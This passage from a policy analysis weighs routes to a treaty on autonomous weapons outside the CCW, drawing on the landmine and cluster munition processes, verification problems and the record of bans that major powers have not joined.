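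Delegates could raise subjects that the CCW largely leaves aside because it focuses on the law of armed conflict. They discussed how police use of autonomous weapons would affect human rights and how to keep the weapons from armed groups. A treaty negotiated under the Assembly could cover both. The Assembly's 2025 resolution also mentioned the risks of an arms race and of weapons reaching "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

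Some delegations liked New York because every UN member has a mission there, unlike in Geneva, and because the Assembly does not need consensus. But most wanted the CCW to remain the main forum for the time being and saw the consultations as a supplement to it. Nothing concrete followed, and Bruun and colleagues think governments were waiting to see what the expert group would achieve in 2026 before committing themselves elsewhere.

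The draft resolution of October 2026 kept this arrangement, leaving the negotiating to the CCW's parties. Press reports of the draft mention no separate General Assembly conference. The draft therefore defers to the CCW, as Creutz had observed the earlier texts did, apart from the New York consultations.

The parties met three weeks later and did not do what the Assembly's committee had asked. The Assembly can next pass a resolution setting up a separate conference at its regular session in autumn 2027, which would put the first negotiating session in 2028. Sponsors who did not want to wait could ask the Assembly to consider the matter between its main sessions, as it did in September 1996 and April 2013. A majority of UN members, 97 states, could also request a special session.

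On military AI more broadly, the Assembly has gone about as far as it did on autonomous weapons in 2025. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes an "informal exchange", again without a mandate to negotiate, that the UN disarmament office organised in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 under an Assembly resolution.

### Would a second forum duplicate the work?

Creutz warns that turning to other forums may duplicate efforts and further alienate the states with the most advanced armed forces, whose participation any rules would need. The objection about duplication is easier to answer than the one about alienation.

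The argument has some merit in practice. Many foreign ministries have only one or two people who follow autonomous weapons, and they cannot give two sets of negotiations their full attention. Two drafts could also end up with different definitions, and governments might then claim to follow whichever was more convenient. The November mandate has strengthened the argument, since the CCW now has an official drafting process that runs until 2028.

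But the CCW has not agreed to negotiate a treaty, so an Assembly conference that negotiated one would be doing different work. It would also be open to the 67 or so UN members outside the convention. The conference could meet in Geneva, with many of the same delegates and the expert group's latest draft available to them. The exchange on military AI took place there, and Bruun and colleagues suggest that diplomats based in the city may be better placed to keep overlapping processes from repeating each other.

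Russia calls talks outside the CCW counterproductive, but it proposed the Assembly's 2019 cybercrime negotiations even though the Council of Europe already had a cybercrime convention that other states could join. The United States and the European Union voted against the negotiations, partly because of that convention, but they took part and let the Assembly adopt the treaty without a vote.

That history is less reassuring about the risk of alienating the major powers. Western governments joined the cybercrime talks because they expected to shape the result. The United States has given no sign that it would do the same for autonomous weapons. When it voted against the resolution on military AI in 2025, it warned of "a global governance regime" and called attempts to determine AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee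 Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Given how strongly it objected to a three-day discussion, it would very probably boycott a treaty conference, and Russia might too.

Other governments could follow them, including Japan, South Korea and some of the countries on NATO's eastern flank that abstained in 2024. The 163 votes in October 2026 were for talks in the CCW, so support for talks elsewhere is lower, perhaps much lower.

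Supporters of the Assembly route can reply that the major powers' presence in Geneva has weakened the talks there. In 2026, Russia and the United States used it to remove safeguards from the text and the word "protocol" from the mandate, and neither has promised to accept even what remains. This is a good answer to anyone who believes that patience in the CCW will bring both countries into a strong treaty, but it is less persuasive to a government that would settle for a modest text that both would join.

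Sponsors could reduce both problems by making the conference conditional. A resolution in 2027 could schedule negotiations for 2029 and cancel them if the CCW adopted a protocol by the end of 2028. The expert group would keep its subject and deadline in the meantime, and governments that prefer the CCW could vote for the resolution without abandoning the talks there. Russia and the United States would probably call this an ultimatum. They could still block a protocol in the CCW, but they would know that doing so would lead to a conference that could decide by vote.

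## A treaty conference outside the UN, as for landmines and cluster munitions

States can negotiate a treaty without the UN's permission. A government can invite others to its capital to agree on rules and adopt a text. The treaty binds the states that ratify it as firmly as one negotiated at the UN. Groups of states negotiated treaties this way on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both times after the CCW had produced less than they wanted.

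### Landmines, 1996–1999

The CCW's first review conference closed on 3 May 1996 with an amended mines protocol that restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them all. More than 40 states already wanted a complete ban. As the conference ended, Canada's delegation announced that it would host a meeting of those states later that year, according to Maslen and Herby's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998). Both men had been in the ICRC's delegation to the later treaty talks.

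Fifty states took full part in the Ottawa meeting of 3–5 October 1996, and another 24 observed. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), a government had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban to take full part. In the closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The invitation surprised the delegates, and the plan was far from certain to work.

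Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none to urge states to pursue a binding ban, but did not convene talks. Governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997 and ways of checking compliance in Bonn in April. In Brussels in June, 97 of the roughly 155 states present signed a declaration that sent Austria's third draft to a final conference in Oslo. Only states that supported the declaration could vote there, though others could attend as observers.

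The Oslo conference opened on 1 September. If participants could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide. The United States had decided to take part only two weeks earlier. According to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), it wanted to keep anti-personnel mines in Korea and in packs that also contained anti-tank mines, and to be able to leave the treaty if attacked. It would also have accepted a long delay with much the same effect. African states made up about a third of the participants and wanted no exceptions, so they could block a two-thirds majority for these demands.

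On 16 September the conference gave the United States 24 hours for more consultations, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*. Velin writes that the United States then withdrew because it knew it would lose a vote. The remaining participants formally adopted the treaty on 18 September without a vote. Maslen and Herby count 121 states that signed in Ottawa that December, while the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's anniversary note (2017) gives the number as 122. The treaty needed forty ratifications and entered into force on 1 March 1999.

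### Cluster munitions, 2006–2010

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode and can kill people years later. Israel used cluster munitions on a large scale in Lebanon in the summer of 2006. That October, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed that the CCW negotiate a binding agreement. Human Rights Watch reproduces their text in *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*.

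About thirty countries supported a negotiating mandate at the review conference in November, but several others opposed it. The parties instead adopted a British proposal for further expert talks, the only proposal nobody opposed. Mexico called the mandate for these talks inadequate but said it did not want to block consensus "as done by some delegations", according to Reaching Critical Will. On 17 November, the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start separate talks.

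Forty-nine states met in Oslo in February 2007. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2007), the campaign for a ban, reported that all but Japan, Poland and Romania supported the final declaration. The Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Declaration* (2007) committed states to conclude by 2008 a binding ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but it did not define which ones those were. Britain, France and Germany could therefore join while hoping to keep some of their own.

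*How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) follows the talks through Lima, Vienna and Wellington. A core group of seven states wrote the drafts and decided which proposals to include, so no delegation could put a phrase in brackets. In Wellington, several allies of the United States demanded changes to the draft. The New Zealand chair, Don MacKay, refused to negotiate the text there and put their proposals in a separate document. To take part in the final negotiations, a state had to support a declaration that made the core group's draft the starting point.

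Those negotiations opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008, again with a two-thirds rule. On the first day the Irish president of the conference, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, told delegates, "we will adopt a Convention by the end of next week". In the second week Britain agreed to give up all its cluster munitions, and O'Ceallaigh presented a complete text that he refused to reopen. He made one exception, because Lebanon would not agree unless he added the word "strongly" to a paragraph on help with clearance. Once Britain had consented, he read the word out as a "correction", and nobody objected.

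On 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions without a vote. In December, 94 states signed it in Oslo. It needed thirty ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 1 August 2010.

### The veto of 2011

The CCW took up cluster munitions again after Norway had started its own process. In June 2007, the United States reversed its position and supported negotiations in the CCW. That November, the parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal", a mandate that Borrie thinks they would probably not have reached without the Oslo talks. Russia said at the time that it was not sure the subject was ready for negotiation, partly because states had not agreed on a definition. An early one-page draft definition contained forty pairs of square brackets.

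Four years later, the parties were considering a draft protocol. According to The Christian Century's *Humanitarian concerns stall cluster bomb accord*, it would have required states to destroy cluster munitions made before 1980 but let them keep using newer ones that failed no more than 1 per cent of the time or had a single safety mechanism. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States supported the draft.

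In August 2011, according to the Arms Control Association, Austria, Mexico and Norway offered a looser text, which they described as a compromise and not their own position. The review conference that November did not take it up. On 23 November, Costa Rica complained that the main draft reflected the views of only a few states. Two days later, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011), more than fifty states said there was no consensus, and the draft failed. The parties gave no further mandate on cluster munitions.

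This time the states that wanted strict rules had used the veto, and they shared the blame by objecting together. They refused because they feared that a weaker protocol would make the weapons look acceptable again, and they could do so safely because their own treaty had been in force for over a year. In September and November 2026, by contrast, supporters of rules on autonomous weapons had no treaty elsewhere and accepted weak texts to keep the work going.

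The refusal left the largest producers, which had stayed out of the 2008 treaty, free of any specific rules on cluster munitions, whereas the draft would have put some limits on them. India's ambassador called the result an "unhappy outcome" (Mehta, 2011, *Statement by Ambassador Sujata Mehta, Permanent Representative of India to the CD*). Some opponents of the draft had also seen value in a second agreement. Ireland's government told the Oireachtas (2012), the Irish parliament, that it had been willing to negotiate one for states that could not yet join the ban, provided that the agreement was strong and compatible with the 2008 treaty.

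### How a stand-alone process works

Both processes followed the same five steps:

1. **A core group forms.** A few governments from different regions write the drafts, share out the meetings and win over their neighbours. One of them makes the public invitation.
2. **States accept the goal before they negotiate.** Any government may observe, but only those that sign a declaration can take part in the final decisions.
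3. **The group sets a deadline.** Canada gave states about fourteen months to sign a treaty, and the Oslo declaration gave them until the end of 2008 to conclude one.
4. **A vote is available.** Two thirds can adopt the text if talks fail, although neither conference needed to vote.
5. **The treaty needs few ratifications.** Any forty states could bring the landmine treaty into force, and any thirty the cluster munitions treaty. No particular state had to be among them.

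The declaration did not screen out every state that wanted a weaker ban. Britain, France and Germany endorsed its goal in 2007 and then spent a year trying to exempt weapons they owned. But they argued about the scope of a ban, not about whether to have a treaty, and the core group could reject their amendments without ending the talks.

The voting rule mattered even though nobody used it. A participant in the landmine talks told Velin that the chairs could look for the majority's view instead of consensus. In Dublin, the president's promise to adopt a treaty was credible because two thirds of the delegations could adopt one. The president of the 2026 review conference could not make such a promise.

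| Stage | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointing CCW result | 3 May 1996 | 17 November 2006 |
| First conference ends | 5 October 1996, after 5 months | 23 February 2007, after 3 months |
| States adopt the treaty | 18 September 1997, after another 11½ months | 30 May 2008, after another 15 months |
| Signing begins | 3 December 1997, after another 2½ months | 3 December 2008, after another 6 months |
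| The treaty enters into force | 1 March 1999, after another 15 months | 1 August 2010, after another 20 months |
| Total | 34 months | 44½ months |

### Who could lead and pay

Much of a core group for an autonomous weapons treaty already exists. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the 2026 review conference for a binding protocol within a year. Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to the core groups on both landmines and cluster munitions. Belgium helped to lead the landmine process, New Zealand helped to lead the one on cluster munitions, and Brazil was in the core group for the nuclear weapons ban.

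The seven lack a government that will do what Canada and Norway did. According to Fortune (2021), some campaigners thought that New Zealand, Norway, Germany or the Netherlands might be persuaded. Germany now looks less likely, because in 2026 it would not commit to a binding result. Norway still wants one. Løvold reports that the Norwegian Red Cross has urged the Norwegian government to prepare a separate process, but only the government can send the invitations.

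A state that hosts a treaty conference needs money as well as conviction. In 2007 and 2008 Norway paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend the cluster munitions talks, through a programme that the UN Development Programme helped to run. This helped broaden participation. Forty-nine mostly Western states came to the first meeting in Oslo, but 138 countries registered for Vienna ten months later, including many that had suffered from cluster munitions and some that had never joined the CCW. In Dublin, informal sessions on the definition, the most important part of the treaty, often had no French or Spanish interpreters, which made them harder for some delegations to follow. Negotiators on autonomous weapons would have to discuss sensors and software, so small delegations would need technical experts as well as travel funding.

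The CCW's own talks would continue until 2028, which could give hesitant governments an excuse to stay away from a conference outside it. CCW talks did not have that effect in the cluster munitions case. The CCW agreed on its mandate to "negotiate a proposal" in November 2007, and a month later the separate treaty talks in Vienna drew twice as many countries as the round in Lima had in May. But governments that attended both sets of talks already had good reason to doubt the CCW, since China and Russia had accepted its mandate only reluctantly.

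### A text is already on the table

Axworthy issued his invitation before anyone had circulated a draft treaty, and the Oslo process began with a one-page declaration. Negotiators on autonomous weapons would start with the CCW expert group's rolling text, which 76 states had described by September 2026 as a basis for negotiations. Fourteen NATO members, including France and Germany, were among the first 42 to do so, according to Article 36.

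The sponsors could start from the stronger draft of December 2025, as with an Article 8 request, and no single state could block the result at a conference outside the UN. *Code and Conflict*, an analysis by the New York office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, concludes that a broad range of countries could now negotiate a legal instrument, though some policy questions need more work.

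This advantage is smaller than it looks. Some governments probably supported the rolling text because most of its limits were only recommendations. If a core group made those limits binding and added a ban on weapons that target people, it would lose some of the 76. Negotiators could copy most of the missing final clauses from the 1997 and 2008 treaties.

### A weapon defined by how people use it

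An anti-personnel mine is a physical object that everyone negotiating the 1997 treaty could recognise, count and destroy, but governments still fought over its definition. The treaty defines it as a mine designed to explode when a person is present, comes near or touches it. The CCW protocol covered only mines "primarily" designed for this purpose, and the negotiators removed the word because it left a loophole. The United States then proposed to count an anti-personnel mine near an anti-tank mine as a device that protects the larger mine. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

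Cluster munitions were harder to define, and defining them took most of the process. The final treaty bans all cluster munitions, but its definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can destroy and deactivate itself, and finds and attacks a single target. This exclusion covers the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells whose submunitions use their own sensors to search for armoured vehicles.

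Those shells appear to fit the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2008 states chose not to ban them, partly because they select their own targets, which made them less likely to scatter explosives among civilians. States negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to decide whether to keep the shells legal. Under the two-tier approach they probably could, since the shells search a small area for a few moments and look for military vehicles. But a conference that set out to ban all weapons that choose their own targets would soon face objections from Germany, France and Sweden, which already own such shells.

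For most autonomous weapons, the law would have to depend on how long the weapon searches, over what area, for what kind of target and under whose supervision. An inspector cannot determine these limits by looking at a drone in a warehouse, and a software update can change some of them. Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group that belongs to the campaign for a ban, concedes in *The Machines Aren't Waiting* that the issues are far more challenging than they were for landmines, partly because the technology is no longer confined to a few weapon systems.

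Governments could not monitor such rules the way they monitor the destruction of mines. Uppsala University (2026) argues that states accept verification only when they both trust one another and feel vulnerable, and that this chance has passed. The landmine negotiators faced a milder version of the problem. Germany wanted real verification, while Mexico opposed it. The ICRC asked states not to let the dispute delay the ban, because most states had complied with earlier bans on particular weapons that had no verification. The final treaty included annual reports and fact-finding missions. Reports could work for autonomous weapons too, if states described their tests and legal reviews, but outsiders would find them much harder to check.

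The Oslo process began with the imprecise phrase "unacceptable harm", and negotiators settled its meaning fifteen months later. A declaration on autonomous weapons could likewise commit states to ban those that people cannot adequately control and to regulate the rest. Negotiators would then have to define "adequately" in terms a commander could apply.

### Harm that is hard to trace

In the 1990s, mines were killing and injuring civilians in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia, and survivors came to the negotiations. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and Maslen and Herby also mention the press attention that followed. Survivors of cluster munitions attended the Dublin talks, and 22 affected countries had met in Belgrade in October 2007.

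Physical evidence changed minds in the cluster munitions talks. Several governments claimed that modern submunitions designed to self-destruct were safe. In Vienna, Norwegian military researchers, an aid organisation and a British bomb disposal expert presented a study of one such model, the M85. The study compared test results with surveys of unexploded M85s in Lebanon and showed that the weapon failed far too often. Borrie writes that the presentation made a strong impression on the delegates.

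Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have no comparable study. Drones kill many civilians. Deen reports that attacks over one weekend in Sudan killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, but a person may have picked the target in each attack. Stop Killer Robots points to civilian deaths linked to military AI in Gaza and Iran, but those involved mostly decision-support systems, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Surveyors can count unexploded bomblets left in a field, but evidence that software chose a target may exist only in the files of the army that fired.

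The lack of visible victims would make it harder to win over parliaments and the press, but it is not a good argument against acting early. Maslen and Herby ended their account of the landmine treaty by asking whether civilians must suffer appalling losses before states regulate a new weapon, and they saw hope in the ban on blinding lasers. But that ban came from the CCW, and no stand-alone conference has yet banned a weapon before it did widespread harm.

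### The leaders of 1997 and 2008 are rearming

Fourteen governments belonged to one or both core groups as Human Rights Watch lists them, counting Canada and Norway. Five are NATO members: Belgium, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. In The Hague in June 2025, NATO's leaders agreed to spend 5 per cent of national output on defence and related security by 2035, up from a target of 2 per cent. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, the Philippines and Switzerland have also announced larger military budgets. At least ten of the fourteen are therefore rearming. The other four are the Holy See, Mexico, Peru and South Africa.

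Austria, Ireland and New Zealand are still among the strongest supporters of a treaty, so a larger military budget does not by itself turn a government against one. But it does mean the government would have more to give up. In 1997 and 2008, many armies were giving up old stocks they could do without. On the day the Dublin talks opened, retired British generals wrote to The Times that their country should scrap its cluster munitions. Today's generals are buying drones because of what they have seen in Ukraine, and are more likely to ask for exceptions. Five countries on or near Russia's border have left the landmine treaty since December 2025, though none of them had been in its core group.

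NATO members would also worry about fighting alongside the United States. This was almost the last dispute settled in Dublin. Britain feared that it would break the treaty if American forces stored cluster munitions at bases on British territory, and other allies feared that their soldiers could be prosecuted after joint operations. The negotiators added an article that lets members take part in operations with states outside the treaty, which campaigners sharply criticised. Autonomous weapons would make this problem worse, because allied forces increasingly share the sensor data and networks that such weapons depend on. An ally might supply the data for an American strike that its own forces could not lawfully carry out.

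The two-tier approach reduces these drawbacks, which may explain why so many NATO members support negotiations on the rolling text. They might not support the same text at a conference that the United States had refused to attend.

### Are fifteen months enough?

The claim that states can negotiate a treaty within fifteen months is based on Bonnie Docherty's 2022 report for Human Rights Watch. She found that the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons each took seven to fifteen months from the start of the process to adoption.

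The dates support the claim, but how long each treaty took depends on the starting date. The cluster munitions treaty took 15 months from the Oslo conference of February 2007 and more than 18 from Norway's announcement. The landmine treaty took under a year from Axworthy's invitation, but more than 16 months from the CCW's failure. None of these figures includes ratification. The landmine treaty entered into force 29 months after its first conference, and the cluster munitions treaty 41 months after its first.

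The five main conferences on cluster munitions, from Oslo to Dublin, took about 23 working days in total, while the CCW's expert group needed thirty just to agree on its elements. The expert group took longer because, unlike the conferences, it had to satisfy Russia and the United States, not because the subject was too complicated.

Docherty's three examples are all successful negotiations among states that wanted the same thing, which is one reason they went quickly, according to the 2022 report. They therefore show how fast willing states can work, but not how fast negotiations in the CCW could go. All three treaties also ban a whole class of weapon, apart from the exceptions in the definition of cluster munitions. No stand-alone process has yet produced a treaty that permits some uses of a weapon and forbids others.

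Governments have already discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW for thirteen years. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions left the CCW after one failed attempt. Staying longer has reduced momentum, but it has produced most of a draft.

Fifteen months is therefore realistic for a modest treaty among states that accept the December draft as their starting point. A stricter treaty that still included most of NATO would probably take closer to two years because of the disputes over joint operations and existing weapons. If a host held the first conference in spring 2027, the faster schedule would produce a treaty by summer 2028, while the CCW's expert group was still at work. Supporters could then refuse a weak CCW text, as they did in 2011, and still have a treaty.

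## What a treaty can do when major military powers stay out

The main objection to a treaty outside the CCW is that China, Russia and the United States would probably not join it. None of them has joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Those treaties have been in force for 27 and 16 years, long enough to test how much a ban can achieve without the major powers.

The most detailed figures come from two campaign groups. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes *Landmine Monitor* every year, and the Cluster Munition Coalition publishes *Cluster Munition Monitor*. Both groups want the bans to succeed, but their reports also record violations and rising casualties. The mine casualties in the table include people hurt by other explosives left behind after fighting.

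| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks the parties have destroyed | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions with 179 million submunitions |
| Non-parties that make the weapon or have not ruled it out | 12 (2025) | 18 (2026) |
| Casualties in 2024 | 6,279 | 314 |
| Casualties in 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |
| Use by a party | Ukraine, in the current war | None confirmed |

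### Stockpiles and producers

Both treaties have had their greatest effect on stockpiles. By late 2025, 94 parties had finished destroying their mines, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). New members have four years to do this. Armies seldom scrap usable weapons by a fixed date unless the law requires it, so the treaty probably deserves most of the credit, although armies would have scrapped some old mines anyway. Greece missed its deadline in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010, and both still hold mines. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 42 parties to the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared.

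Production of anti-personnel mines has also shrunk. More than fifty countries once made them. In 2025 the Monitor listed twelve that still made them or had not ruled it out, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing them. Cluster munitions are less encouraging. The 2026 report found evidence of new production in nine countries, all outside the treaty: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea.

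The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). This decline is weaker evidence of the ban's effect, because donors could have paid for clearance without a ban. The United States, the largest donor, never joined the treaty.

### Casualties

The casualty figures are much less favourable. The news site Common Dreams reports that monitors recorded 165,724 people killed or injured between 1999 and 2024, an average of about 6,400 a year. The 2025 total is above that average. Casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, but new wars then reversed most of the decline.

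These totals are a poor measure of the landmine treaty's effect, because many of the casualties come from other explosives. In 2024 factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties, about a quarter. Improvised mines, which armed groups often make themselves, caused 2,077. Still, casualties from factory-made mines had tripled since 2020 and were the highest since 2011.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use explains many of the 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, the most in any country. But about nine tenths of the worldwide increase came from Syria, where casualties rose from 1,015 to 1,602. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), after the Assad government fell, Syrians were returning to land that was already contaminated.

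Myanmar and Syria, both outside the landmine treaty, had half of all landmine casualties in 2025. Ukraine had 927 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties, in a war between two countries that never joined the ban on those weapons. Neither treaty has protected civilians from armies outside it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same limit.

### How much was the treaties' doing?

Comparing members with non-members makes the treaties look more effective than they are, because the governments that needed the weapons least were the most willing to give them up. No party to the cluster munitions treaty is confirmed to have used the weapons since joining, but few of the 112 parties have fought a large war against another state in that time.

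Ukraine, a party to the landmine treaty, is a harder test because it has been fighting an invader that uses mines on a large scale. *Landmine Monitor 2026* found that Ukraine was also using them, in breach of the treaty.

Poland's conduct is better evidence that the treaty has an effect of its own. Its foreign ministry said that Poland could start making mines once its six-month withdrawal period ended on 20 February 2026, according to a Reuters report that Common Dreams relayed. Poland wanted the mines urgently but still gave notice and waited, which suggests that a ban restrains a government that takes its obligations seriously until its withdrawal takes effect.

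### The United States, Russia and China

For a long time the United States came close to following the landmine treaty without joining it. Before 2024 it exported no banned mines, made no new ones and used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). The treaty cannot explain all of this, because the United States banned exports in 1992, five years before states signed the treaty, and its forces had little reason to lay minefields in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

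The United States loosened its policy on anti-personnel mines when they became useful again. In November and December 2024, the Biden administration announced two transfers of the mines to Ukraine, calling them a "limited exception". Abramson found it unclear whether the Trump administration had continued the transfers. On 2 December 2025, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the restrictive 2022 policy. American forces may now use mines anywhere, and regional commanders may decide where to lay mines that stop working after a set time.

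The United States also made at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in September that the United States and Türkiye had both disclosed plans to send Ukraine cluster munitions. The month before, the State Department had notified Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International (2026).

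Neither treaty has visibly restrained Russia, which has used both mines and cluster munitions throughout the war in Ukraine and has fired North Korean cluster munitions. China makes cluster munitions and has not ruled out making mines, but neither Monitor lists it among recent users. Since China has not fought a major war in the lifetime of either treaty, it is hard to tell from its record whether it would hold back in one.

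### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania, the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty, did so on 6 March 2025, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Between 27 June and 20 August that year, Lithuania and four other states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

| State | Landmine treaty | Cluster munitions treaty |
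|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Left in December 2025 | Never joined |
| Latvia | Left in December 2025 | Never joined |
| Lithuania | Left in December 2025 | Left in March 2025 |
| Finland | Left in January 2026 | Never joined |
| Poland | Left on 20 February 2026 | Never joined |
| Ukraine | Still a party, but says it has suspended the treaty | Never joined |

All five said they were responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Polish plans run to millions of mines. Poland intends to lay mines along its eastern border and may export some to Ukraine.

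Ukraine told the other parties in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while that state is at war. In December the other parties rejected the suspension at a meeting that Ukraine did not attend, but they had no means of making Ukraine comply.

These exits support the objection to a treaty without the major powers. A power that stays out can use the weapon against its neighbours, who then want it too. If Russia deployed autonomous weapons in large numbers, states on its border would have the same reason to leave a treaty restricting those weapons, or never to join it.

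The withdrawals have not spread widely so far, though. Norway, which also borders Russia, has remained in both treaties. The landmine treaty had 166 parties before the five withdrawals, and Lebanon has since joined. At the December meeting, the parties expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, called that wording too weak. All of these states except Colombia later sponsored the proposal to negotiate an autonomous weapons protocol within a year.

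A new treaty could require states to give longer notice before leaving. The landmine treaty requires six months' notice, while a CCW protocol requires a year. Longer notice would give a government more time to reconsider, but it might also discourage states that fear an attack from joining.

### Why breaches would be hard to see

Mines and cluster munitions leave physical evidence, such as fragments that can show where a weapon was made. North Korean munitions found in Ukraine helped investigators conclude that North Korea had supplied Russia. But investigators could not establish who had used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026. A researcher told The National (2026) that they also could not verify allegations that Israel or the United States had used them in Iran that year.

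With autonomous weapons, investigators would have to find out what the software did. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones. According to Ploughshares, people chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish the attack by itself if it lost its signal. Under the ICRC's definition, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon. If a software update let it search the airfield and pick any bomber it recognised, it would become one without any change to its airframe, camera or explosive.

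The second version might still be lawful under the two-tier approach, since it would attack military objects in a small area. An inspector would therefore need to know how the crew had set the limits as well as what the software could do. Several kinds of evidence could help, but each has a weakness:

- The drone's camera and processor show what it may have been capable of, but not how it chose a particular target.
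- An inspector could test a copy of the software, but the army could load a different version the next day.
- A log of each launch and each human confirmation could settle many cases, but the army that fired the weapon holds it and could alter or withhold it.
- A working radio link shows that an operator could have intervened, but not that anyone did.
- If a few operators launch hundreds of drones that strike within a minute, people cannot have examined each target. This inference works only for large attacks.

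A treaty would have to rely mainly on its members' reports about themselves. Governments that wanted to prove their compliance could open their records and weapons tests to other members.

Rules about a weapon's design would be easier to check than rules about its use in a particular attack. Manuals, contracts and training courses may show that a weapon cannot be switched off, or that it is meant to search for people. An army can hide such documents, but it is difficult to equip thousands of soldiers with a weapon and never describe how it works. Investigators may be unable to find out whether a drone chose its own target in a particular attack.

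### Stigma

A treaty can stigmatize a weapon even among governments that have not joined it. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reports that Cambodia and Israel, both outside the cluster munitions treaty, protested when others allegedly used the weapons against them. Israel's protest is stronger evidence of this stigma because Israel produces cluster munitions itself.

The embarrassment has often failed to prevent use. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. A government may accept the criticism if it believes a weapon will help it in a war.

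Stigma would be weaker for autonomous weapons, because a government could say that a person had chosen the target and nobody could easily disprove it. But a state that claims never to let machines choose human targets cannot openly advertise a weapon that does so or boast about it to its own troops. This restraint would probably slow the weapon's spread more than it would change the conduct of an army already using it in secret.

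### Money and suppliers

Banks and pension funds in member states can refuse to invest in companies that make a banned weapon, and member states can stop exporting parts. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, ended production in 2016, citing the difficulty of getting approval for foreign sales. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped too. But a determined government with money can revive an industry that private investors have abandoned. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

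Cutting off the supply of autonomous weapons would be harder. Many of the parts are civilian cameras, processors and software. Ploughshares counts about 17,600 start-ups in NATO countries working on technology with both civilian and military uses, too many for any bank to exclude. Treaty members could still ban exports of finished weapons and of software written to select targets. If France, Germany, Italy and Sweden joined, buyers would lose several important suppliers.

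Such a ban might also help to keep the weapons from armed groups. Ploughshares notes that groups in at least nine African countries have already used drones. But the ban might not stop a group that buys a civilian drone and adds free software, because that group doesn't need an arms manufacturer.

A treaty could also help companies that do not want to make these weapons. Creutz reports that after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. A firm based in a member state could tell a foreign customer that the law of the firm's home country forbade the sale. A treaty that the United States had not joined would not give this protection to an American firm selling to the American government.

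### Allies

Joint military operations are the most promising way to influence the United States. Under the cluster munitions treaty, members that fight alongside non-members must try to discourage them from using the weapons. A similar clause on autonomous weapons would apply often, since allies share so much targeting data.

Suppose Germany and the Netherlands joined a treaty and the United States did not. Before a joint operation, German and Dutch lawyers would have to decide which American weapons could receive their countries' data. American planners might find it simpler to adopt limits that all three forces could follow than to keep separate data for each weapon.

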